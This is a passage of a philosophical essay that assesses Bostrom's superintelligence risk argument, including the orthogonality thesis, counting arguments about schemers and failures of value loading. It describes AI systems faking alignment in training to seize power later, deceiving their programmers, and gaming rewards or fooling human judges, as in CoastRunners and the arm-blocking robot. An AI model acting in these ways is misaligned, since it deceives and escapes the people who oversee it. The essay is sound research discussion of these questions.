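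*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money), suggests several ways we might get such a world. Goals compatible with human life could be about as easy to build as any others, and nearly all developers want them. Developers might build AI systems as limited services instead of general optimizers. Or a machine might need to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behavior well. The post does not assess how likely any of these possibilities are.

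Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that it leaves this open. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that argues for the thesis, the thesis implies nothing about whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a nice one. To rule out the benign world, the argument needs the **selection premise**: the process that produces the AI's final goals will probably yield goals that conflict with human survival or control.

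**The AI has an odd goal and is quickly satisfied.** The first superintelligence in this world has only one goal, to put a strawberry on a particular plate. It considers simple plans first and takes the first one it judges at least 95% likely to succeed. It puts the strawberry on the plate, checks that it is there, and stops. More computers and better defenses would make it very slightly more certain of success, so in Bostrom's sense it has a reason to gather resources, but it doesn't act on that reason.

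Bostrom considers an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. He warns that the first plan it thinks of might be to make success as probable as possible, even if that means turning the galaxy into infrastructure. This is a good reason for an engineer not to rely on the threshold alone. But it shows only that such an AI might be dangerous, which doesn't rule out the strawberry world, and that world only has to be possible.

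The strawberry comes from an exchange in the comments on the LessWrong post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. The post's author argues that people can have such limited goals without causing a catastrophe, and that an AI could too. A defender of the classic arguments asks the author to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, whose foolish inhabitants keep sending orders to put a berry on a plate. The defender says the author would surely ignore the berry, seize the computers and try to help everyone back on Earth. This is a fair objection to using people as evidence, because a person who carries out a small task also has larger goals. But it does not show that an agent with *only* the small goal would seize anything.

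The author also objects to the phrase "vast majority of possible minds", pointing out that Bostrom claims only that his instrumental goals serve "a wide range" of final goals. A wide range can have many exceptions, and the first superintelligence might be one. AI Impacts gives horses as an everyday example of agents with mild goals. They pursue things they want, and are plausibly worth far more to their owners than horses that zealously pursued a single aim would be.

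In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's definition of the convergence thesis. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom connects them with the word "implying", and Thorstad locates the gap there. In the strawberry world, resources would be useful to the AI but it doesn't pursue them, so usefulness alone doesn't imply pursuit. The argument therefore needs the **pursuit premise**, that an AI with such goals will probably choose to seek resources and power.

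**The AI wants resources but also cares about people.** This superintelligence builds many computers to calculate digits of pi, but it also places some value on people surviving and running their own lives. It mines asteroids and covers Mercury with processors, but leaves people the Earth and plenty of room to expand. If it valued people's survival but not their freedom to run their own lives, it might keep them in comfortable captivity, which could still be an existential catastrophe.

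Thorstad makes the same point about himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he wants to be paid, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that to get from Goal Pursuit to a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

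How much the AI must care about people to spare them depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Suppose, with invented figures, that it could get 1,000 units of value from digits of pi by using everything within reach, and that leaving people alone would lose it 1% of this, or 10 units. If it places 50 units of value on people living freely, it will leave them alone. But if the resources within reach are worth 1,000,000 units to it, the same 1% loss is 10,000 units, and 50 is no longer enough to protect people. Thorstad calls this problem "rapid swamping". It would not arise if the AI cared less and less about each extra digit, so that the total never grew very large. The third world is possible if we add that detail, but an AI that cares about people a little won't necessarily be safe.

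The argument therefore needs the **extent premise**: the AI will seek resources and power far enough, and successfully enough, to cause an existential catastrophe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers some support for this premise with its Human Fragility Argument. People can survive only within narrow physical conditions, and most possible future states of the Earth would kill them. An AI powerful enough to transform the planet would therefore probably kill them, "absent any effort" to make it safe. This is persuasive if the AI is indifferent to people, since few of the changes it might make would happen to suit them, but much less so if it cares whether people survive, because it would then avoid changes that would kill them.

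### The repaired argument

With the three additions, the argument has six premises. The list leaves out words such as "may" and "probably" to make the logic easier to check. A final goal "conflicts with human survival or control" if the AI could achieve it more fully or more surely with people dead or no longer in charge.

1. **First-mover premise:** The first superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
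2. **Orthogonality thesis:** A superintelligence can have more or less any final goal.
3. **Selection premise:** The process that produces the first superintelligence's final goals will give it at least one that conflicts with human survival or control.
4. **Instrumental convergence thesis:** More resources and power would help it achieve such a goal.
5. **Pursuit premise:** If it has such a goal, and resources and power would help, it will choose to seek them.
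6. **Extent premise:** If it seeks them and has a decisive strategic advantage, it will seek them far enough, and successfully enough, to cause an existential catastrophe.
7. **Conclusion:** If somebody builds a superintelligence, there will be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence. It has a decisive strategic advantage (premise 1) and a goal that conflicts with human survival or control (premise 3). Resources and power would help it achieve that goal (premise 4), so it seeks them (premise 5). Catastrophe then follows by premise 6. The argument is valid, and the three worlds are no longer counterexamples because each makes a premise false. The selection premise is false in the benign world, the pursuit premise in the strawberry world, and the extent premise in the world where the AI also cares about people.

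The proof never uses premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, so the argument would still be valid without it. The thesis supports the selection premise, which would be false if great intelligence guaranteed good goals. This support is weak, because it removes one reason to doubt the premise without giving a reason to believe it. The instrumental convergence thesis does give a reason to believe the pursuit premise, since an agent is more likely to seek what would be useful to it. The extent premise depends on the first-mover premise, because rivals or governments could stop an AI that had no decisive lead.

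Putting the hedges back weakens the conclusion. Even if each premise is probably true, the chance that all of them are true may be less than half, so the conclusion may not be probable. Each premise also has to be judged assuming the relevant earlier ones hold. For instance, the pursuit premise is about an AI that already has a dangerous goal, so evidence about harmless systems may have little bearing on it.

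What the argument needs also depends on what "default" means. If it means a forecast, the argument needs all three added premises. The failed-loading reading starts with an AI whose goals its makers did not intend, so it already assumes much of what the selection premise is meant to establish. But it still needs the pursuit and extent premises, and it has to allow for unintended goals that are harmless.

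AI Impacts excludes harmless goals by describing the outcomes AI systems prefer as probably "as bad as human extinction". This makes the pursuit and extent premises easier to defend but the selection premise harder, because developers would have to produce a much worse kind of goal.

Other writers have included similar premises when setting out the case. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) lists as a separate proposition that a machine is "unlikely to have goals that are aligned" with human values, although he rejects Bostrom's argument because he doubts that an AI could improve itself fast enough. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith's argument includes the premises that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. Two more premises extend this to the permanent loss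 of human control and an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises correspond closely to selection, pursuit and extent, but none of them concerns a single front-runner.

### What Bostrom supplied elsewhere

A defender can reply that this test is too strict, because Bostrom claimed to see only "the outlines of an argument". Just after his summary, he says we still need to examine whether a project could keep its AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or could shape the AI's values so that achieving them would also achieve enough of what people value. The second question is close to asking whether the selection premise is true.

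The book also supports each addition. For selection, Bostrom argues that crude goals are easier to program than humane ones, and that goals that sound safe can be met in ways their makers would hate. For pursuit, he ends chapter 7 by claiming we can predict that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent instrumental goals, even though we can't predict exactly what it would do. His argument about an AI that keeps checking its paperclips also supports this, but it assumes the AI's only aim is to maximize expected utility.

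As for how far an AI would go to acquire resources, he argues that those in space would become very easy to obtain. Once an AI could build a probe that copies itself, it could colonize much of the observable universe with roughly the resources needed to launch one. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each new resource added very little. An AI that cared only about what happened on one planet might still want distant resources, for computers to plan with and fortifications to protect what it cared about. This is a good reason to expect an AI that seeks resources to go far. But if resources are easy to obtain elsewhere, the AI would also give up less by leaving the Earth alone, which matters if it cares about people even slightly.

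So it would be unfair to say Bostrom overlooked the missing premises. His wording elsewhere is also consistent with the weaker conclusion. At the end of chapter 8, he says that scenarios in which a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage should be viewed with "grave concern", and he begins his discussion of remedies in chapter 9 with "if". Danaher interprets him as saying that a danger this large deserves serious attention even if its overall probability is low. The claim that catastrophe "could easily happen" may be enough to justify that attention.

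The defender in the LessWrong exchange says that when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were developing these arguments, a surprising number of people believed that a smarter AI would automatically be good, or that an AI would harm people only if it hated them or had been programmed to kill. The defender credits the arguments with refuting both beliefs. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* accepts that this was valuable, but argues that there was "too big a jump" from showing that other people were wrong to showing that the arguments for AI risk were right.

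The defender answers with a game played with a loaded die. A player who thought only one symbol was bad, then learns that nearly all of them are, should worry more even though she doesn't know how the die is loaded. The author agrees that people were right to worry more, but points out that developers aim for certain results, and thinks many people became far too confident of disaster. The defender eventually concedes, with 50% confidence, that they may have gone too far.

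## Check what the orthogonality thesis contributes

The repaired argument is valid without the orthogonality thesis, yet many readers treat the thesis as the main reason to fear superintelligence. Some philosophers doubt that the thesis holds for any mind clever enough to escape human control. Other writers think it is true but so weak that we can infer almost nothing from it about the goals a real superintelligence would have.

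### Does "intelligence" keep one meaning?

The two-premise argument for existential risk combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that people could build a superintelligent AI and would lose control of it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

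The premise about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. This fits Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis uses the word to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. A chess program has some of this skill, since it searches for winning moves without evaluating whether winning matters.

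Müller and Cannon then suppose that "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People can think about their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Somebody brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that as a wasted life. A mind that surpasses people in virtually every domain should also be able to think about its goals and change them, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful.

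Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person, poses no threat because it considers only the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it also considers its power supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back from a task as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why an AI that can step back far enough to notice that it can't win while switched off would stop before noticing that its goal may not be worth pursuing.

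They imagine a vastly improved Go program that, in the usual story, can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find this distinction arbitrary and conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound argument of this form. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake, and that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

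### An AI that understands ethics and doesn't care

Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal. He accepts that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than any human, but he doubts that this would change its goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping the old goal will nearly always be better.

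On the Go program, Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that this is true. One statement supposedly out of the Go program's reach is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false, because killings that leave the number of wins unchanged have zero utility. If it means human happiness, the program can agree that the statement is true and still pursue Go wins.

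The paper's authors asked readers of LessWrong for criticism, explaining that, as they interpret the orthogonality thesis, an agent can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. Several readers raised similar objections. One answered that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that an AI could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked why this would change its behavior. These replies seem right, because Bostrom's thesis is about an AI's final goals and places no limit on its moral beliefs.

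One reader invented a story to show how the world might look to the Go program. A woman learns for certain that everyone she knows is in a secret prison and that the people around her are unconscious figures in a simulation. If White wins a certain game of Go, the prisoners will go free. If Black wins, they will be tortured forever. She would bribe Black's player, protect her own life and gather as much power as she could. If one of the figures told her that some things matter more than Go, she would ignore it. She can still reason well about ethics, but nothing the figures say about their own welfare gives her a reason to stop.

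The discussion also showed why reflection might not make an AI safe even if it changed the AI's goals. The authors had suggested that the results of reflection would not be random, but a reader pointed out that they could still be hostile, for instance if AI systems concluded that humans were evil beings who had enslaved them. An AI occupied with Go might also not reflect on its goals until 30 million years after it had destroyed all life.

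### Could moral truth change an AI's goals?

Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which is part of the dispute. His reasoning would mostly fail if three claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

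Parts of it are popular among philosophers. The 2020 PhilPapers survey included specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65% of them accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism. In its strong form, moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it.

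In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung cites these figures and argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because it affects only how we should describe the machine. Suppose a machine announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists can accept that this could happen and deny only that the machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong, as they would with a psychopath who teaches moral philosophy.

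A realist could answer that such a machine lacks an ability that people have, so it isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But a machine with every other ability would be about as dangerous as one that met the definition.

There is also some evidence that intelligence and good behavior tend to go together in people. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg a striking exception. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, an AI might acquire moral abilities as it develops general intelligence.

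Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. This is a fair answer to Railton's suggestion but a weaker one to Aaronson's observation, which is about the side people took rather than how well they reasoned. The scientists are problematic evidence, though, because they all had human emotions and upbringings, and a machine might share only their intelligence. Dung thinks that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that certain abilities can't be had or learned without particular final goals. He leaves open whether this is true of the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

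*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, raises a narrower objection. It discusses an argument based on David Hume's observation that facts about how the world is do not by themselves settle how it ought to be. The post accepts that this argument is strong when applied to an AI's final goal, but finds it weak when applied to how the AI pursues that goal. An AI might want paperclips and still refuse to kill for them. That would cast doubt on the extent premise, but the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

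So the charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises doesn't seem to defeat the argument. Both premises can use the word to mean the ability to reason well about anything, including ethics, as long as an agent can reason well about ethics without caring about it. Müller and Cannon have not shown that this is impossible. Their question of why an AI's goal should stay fixed while everything else about it changes is a stronger objection. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. A real AI might be confused in the same way, and then its present goal would not reliably predict its later one.

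### What is possible and what is likely

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong and a weak version of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The weak version is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two can be combined.

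They argue against the strong version with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips. When it reaches human level, it realizes its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. So it rewrites its own goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so they can check the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

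This works only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. Miller and colleagues accept the full orthogonality thesis for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent, since it has nobody to reassure. Bostrom's front-runner would be in that position once it had a decisive strategic advantage. The possibility that an AI would change its goal to reassure others therefore matters for his argument only if the AI depends on people for some time first. If it rose very quickly, it would probably never change its goal, and if it could deceive its programmers, it would do better to pretend that it had.

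Both versions are about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how common they will be. This is easy to forget because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". One effective altruist who was worried about the confusion polled other people on what the thesis implies. Of 16 respondents, 14 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that people use the same name for two quite different claims.

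Even if the stronger claim were true, and intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated, that wouldn't imply that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals. If developers gave 95 of every 100 systems benign goals, and did equally well with clever systems and stupid ones, there would be no correlation, and 95% of superintelligences would be benign. To conclude that benign goals are unlikely, we need to know something about how systems get their goals.

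Bostrom claims that crude goals are easier to build into an AI than humane ones. That would make crude goals more likely, so he isn't simply confusing the possible with the probable. But the claim could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true, and it needs evidence about how people make AI systems.

### The vast space of possible minds

There is another way to get from "almost any goal is possible" to "a benign goal is improbable", and it seems to need no knowledge of engineering. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that criticizes this reasoning, states it roughly as follows:

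1. A superintelligence's goals will lie somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny part of that space is compatible with human survival.
3. We have no good reason to believe that training strongly favors that part.
4. So the AI's goals will probably lie somewhere else, and everyone will die.

The second step is plausible, since anyone can make up endlessly many harmful goals by replacing paperclips with other objects. The argument is vulnerable at the third step. Almost every possible sequence of piano notes is noise, but somebody who hears a piano through an open window should expect music, because pianists don't choose notes at random. Similarly, if developers are aiming at benign goals, we can't infer how often they will succeed from the fraction of possible goals that are benign.

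A defender might say that we know too little about the process to assume that it favors any outcome, so we should give every outcome the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. But the probabilities it gives depend on what counts as one outcome.

Suppose there are only 10,000 final goals an AI could have. Of these, 9,000 are about objects such as paperclips, 500 are about numbers such as the digits of pi, 400 are about animals and 100 are about people. Suppose also that humanity survives only if the AI has one of the goals about people. There are at least three ways to divide these possibilities into equally probable options.

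| Basis for dividing the goals | Number of possibilities | Number in which humanity survives | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether humanity survives | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| What the goal is about | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| The exact goal | 10,000 | 100 | 1/100 |

All three rows describe the same AI and the same 10,000 goals. The last row is the most detailed, but that is no reason to prefer it, because we can always add more detail. If somebody thinks of another 90,000 objects for an AI to collect, the probability of survival in the last row falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000, even though the longer list gives no new information about what any developer will build.

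Mathematicians know a similar problem as Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses to make the same point. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, so that the triangle's corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than each of the triangle's sides? There are at least three reasonable ways to work it out:

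- Choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the center. The probability is 1/2.
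- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method gives equal weight to something, but none is correct until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Choosing the most detailed division doesn't solve the problem here, because there are infinitely many chords, and the same may be true of goals.

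A reader objects in the comments on the post that this uncertainty offers little comfort. The reader argues that there may be no single right way to divide the space of goals, but friendly goals are rare under almost every division unless somebody builds in a preference for friendliness. The reader also asks whether we should give even odds to a superintelligence that spends its time building anime catgirls, because it either will or won't. Clearly we should not, so the first row of the table is no more trustworthy than the last.

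The author answers that counting the ways of dividing the space is just another counting argument. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. But natural selection produces clever animals with legs all the time, without anyone arranging it. The author doesn't claim to know that benign goals are like legs, only that we can't find out by looking at the space of possibilities.

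The biological example shows convincingly that a small share of the possibilities can account for a large share of the results. It does not show that this will happen with AI. The author also concedes that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how people train AI systems.

### The counting argument that Belrose and Pope attack

The best-known criticism of counting arguments is about schemers, AIs that pretend to share their makers' aims while secretly planning to gain power for their own. Carlsmith argued in a report on scheming that a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training so that it could gain power later, while an AI that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to behave as well in training. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

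Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers that training adjusts. It overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to fail on new examples than to get them right, so the same reasoning implies that trained networks nearly always overfit, but they usually don't.

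They illustrate this with a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 examples. An enormous number of rules would give the right answers for those 992 pairs and any answers for the rest. The fraction of these rules that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but networks trained on this problem do learn to add.

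Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent the bad rules. The experimenters rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and these networks ended up almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although bad solutions lay close to its path. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

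Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody should count settings of a network's parameters rather than rules, because training chooses settings, and many settings can produce the same rule. Suppose that 1,000 settings fit the training examples, of which 900 produce correct addition and the other 100 each produce a different wrong rule. Only one of the 101 rules is right, so counting rules makes success look less than 1% likely, while counting settings makes it 90% likely. On this view, a proper counting argument predicts that networks will learn to add, so their success is no evidence against counting.

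This is a good reply to the parody, but it makes the original argument harder to use. To show that schemers are common, one now has to show that they take up a large share of the settings, and Hubinger himself thinks nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count effectively. The dispute is another example of how much the conclusion depends on what is counted.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a different reason for distrusting the parody. Overfitting shows up as poor performance on new examples, but a capable schemer would do well on them whatever its goal, because doing well is part of its plan. So success on ordinary tests is good evidence that a network has learned to add, but weaker evidence that a very capable AI has the goals its makers wanted. The commenter accepts that this matters little for systems that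 can't yet plan this way.

Another participant in that discussion wonders what counting contributes once people give some possibilities more weight than others. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 60% because the evidence makes some guesses far more probable than the rest. A defender replies that any sensible weighting still leaves most of the probability on goals that people wouldn't want. That may be so, but then the conclusion depends on the weights, and somebody has to defend them.

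Carlsmith defends a more modest version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, though the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but that gives us little reason to rule out Chinese food. Carlsmith adds that evidence of Bob's tastes could quickly outweigh the count, and that evidence about what training favors could do the same.

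The restaurant example shows that counts can be useful when we know little else. But the number of Chinese restaurants in a city is connected to what people there eat, since a restaurant without customers closes. The number of goals we can list has no such connection to what developers produce. Carlsmith's argument gives us a reason not to dismiss schemers, as he intends, but not a reason to think they are probable.

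Matthew Barnett, who commented on another copy of the essay, agrees that the counting arguments are weak but thinks the title and the figure of 0.1% are overconfident. He suggests that scheming would more plausibly arise because the way people train AI systems might reward it. Belrose and Pope have refuted one argument for expecting schemers, but the conclusion could still be true.

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals can be counted. Some discussions picture an AI as a problem-solving engine with a separate slot for its goal, so that changing what is in the slot would redirect the whole engine. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design, because keeping knowledge ready for every possible goal is inefficient when only a few will ever be needed. They see a goal as mostly a convenient summary of a pattern in a system's behavior. Carlsmith objects that explicit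 goals do explain a good deal of human behavior. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and knows the flight will get him there. An AI that plans like this would have goals in a fairly robust sense, even if it had no slot for them. But it might be impossible to change its goals without also changing its abilities, and in that case a list of every conceivable goal would be a poor guide to the ones it could have acquired.

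### The comfort that orthogonality removes

The orthogonality thesis is most useful against people who expect greater intelligence to make AI safe. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett write that many people seem to assume implicitly that better performance will bring greater safety. If the thesis is true, developers can't rely on that assumption or count on a more capable system to correct the mistakes they made in its goals.

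Suppose somebody gives a probability of 0.6 to the idea that great intelligence guarantees harmless goals. If it does not, she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the first superintelligence will have dangerous ones. Her overall probability of dangerous goals is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. If the orthogonality thesis convinces her that there is no such guarantee, that probability rises to 0.2, so she has good reason to worry more. But the 0.2 came from her beliefs about how developers give an AI its goals, not from the thesis, and somebody with different beliefs could use 0.02 or 0.9 instead.

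The thesis also offers some hope, though people mention this less often. Häggström describes a range of possibilities with orthogonality at one end, where an AI could have almost any goal. At the other end, every sufficiently intelligent AI would end up with the same goal, whatever its makers intended. That might be no better for humanity, even if the goal were morally correct. If morality required only maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Value loading could not prevent this, because the AI would abandon any other goal. If orthogonality holds, a superintelligence can keep a goal that is good for people, and the selection premise depends on whether developers can give it one.

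## Judge how likely value loading is to fail

The case for the selection premise has changed since 2014. Bostrom expected developers to have great trouble giving an AI the goals they intended, because they would have to write down what people want in a form a machine could follow. Developers now train AI systems on text, examples and feedback, which eases that difficulty but makes it hard to know which goals a system has learned.

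### Goals that a machine takes literally

Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. Suppose the goal is "make us smile". In the IEET post, Danaher explains that people interpret such a goal through human biases and filters, so they imagine an AI that tells jokes. A machine without those filters might paralyze everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile.

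The makers could forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles. Bostrom answers that it might then stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the makers change the goal to "make us happy", it might implant electrodes in people's pleasure centers. The makers can only rule out methods they have thought of, and a superintelligence would think of others.

Most faulty software does little harm because it doesn't do much. The failures Bostrom has in mind leave no chance to try again, but *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to this part of the book, points out that they can happen only if somebody first builds an unprecedentedly competent agent.

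One objection is that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. Bostrom agrees, but says its final goal would be the one in its code, not to do what they meant. It would care what they meant only as a means to that goal, for instance so that it could pretend to share their aims while it was still weak.

This reply assumes that the makers fix the goal before the machine can understand them. If a system already understands ordinary language when they give it a goal, they may be able to tell it to do what they mean. Large language models have made this a practical possibility, so the 2014 argument needs support from later research on training.

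### Faulty rewards and goals that don't carry over

In reinforcement learning, as Bales and colleagues describe it, a designer lets a system attempt a task and rewards it according to how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the system to do better next time. Nobody writes the goal into the system directly, and the result can differ in at least two ways from what the designer wanted.

One way value loading can fail is reward misspecification, in which the designer accidentally rewards the wrong behavior. In the classic example, described by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark in 2016, a program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that a program rewarded only for winning may have trouble working out which moves helped, so designers often add rewards for useful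 steps along the way. The CoastRunners program got points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored highly without finishing the race.

The other is goal misgeneralization. The reward may be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations that arise during training. In a 2022 experiment, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a program to collect apples in a simple virtual world while avoiding monsters. It could also pick up shields, which protected it. Monsters were common in training, so picking up shields usually helped. When the experimenters moved the program to a world without monsters, it kept collecting the now useless shields, as if they were worth having for their own sake.

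Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry, based on this result, that a system confusing means with ends might come to want power as a final goal, since power is a reliable means to many ends. Bostrom's argument treats power only as a means. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would be a more direct route to catastrophe, and it would make the selection premise true even if its other goals were harmless.

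Both of these programs were very simple, and anyone watching could see the mistake. Errors are harder to catch when the reward depends on human approval, as it often does for language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a program that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it.

### What training leaves undecided

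Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem goes deeper than faulty rewards. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...*, on the website of their 2025 book, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from its owner, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behavior once the AI was much smarter and had more options. Watching it paint would not reveal which ones it had.

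Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, and they did. But few people now want as many children as possible, and few men donate to sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay $1 to have a million children around the world born with one of their chromosomes. A person has 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children (1,000,000 ÷ 46). Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 49% declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley.

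The barn example shows that good behavior in training is compatible with many different motives. By itself it does not show that dangerous motives are more likely, for the same reason that counting possible goals does not. The argument depends on the comparison with evolution to show that, and the comparison is open to question. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has intentions, checks each generation for unwanted traits and selects against them, and people have bred some very friendly dogs this way.

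The breeding analogy is better in this respect, because developers test and retrain their models. But nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than the breeder, and a dog has few chances to act on preferences its owner failed to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry about what happens when those chances increase. Neither analogy is a good basis for a confident prediction, because evolution gives only one example of a trained mind whose behavior changed greatly when it gained new options, and the many animals we have bred never gained such options.

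### Models that understand what people mean

Thorstad's case against expecting severe failures begins with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumors, because this is the fastest way to test new drugs. Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked whether it would consider infecting everybody if it were a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives and end suffering.

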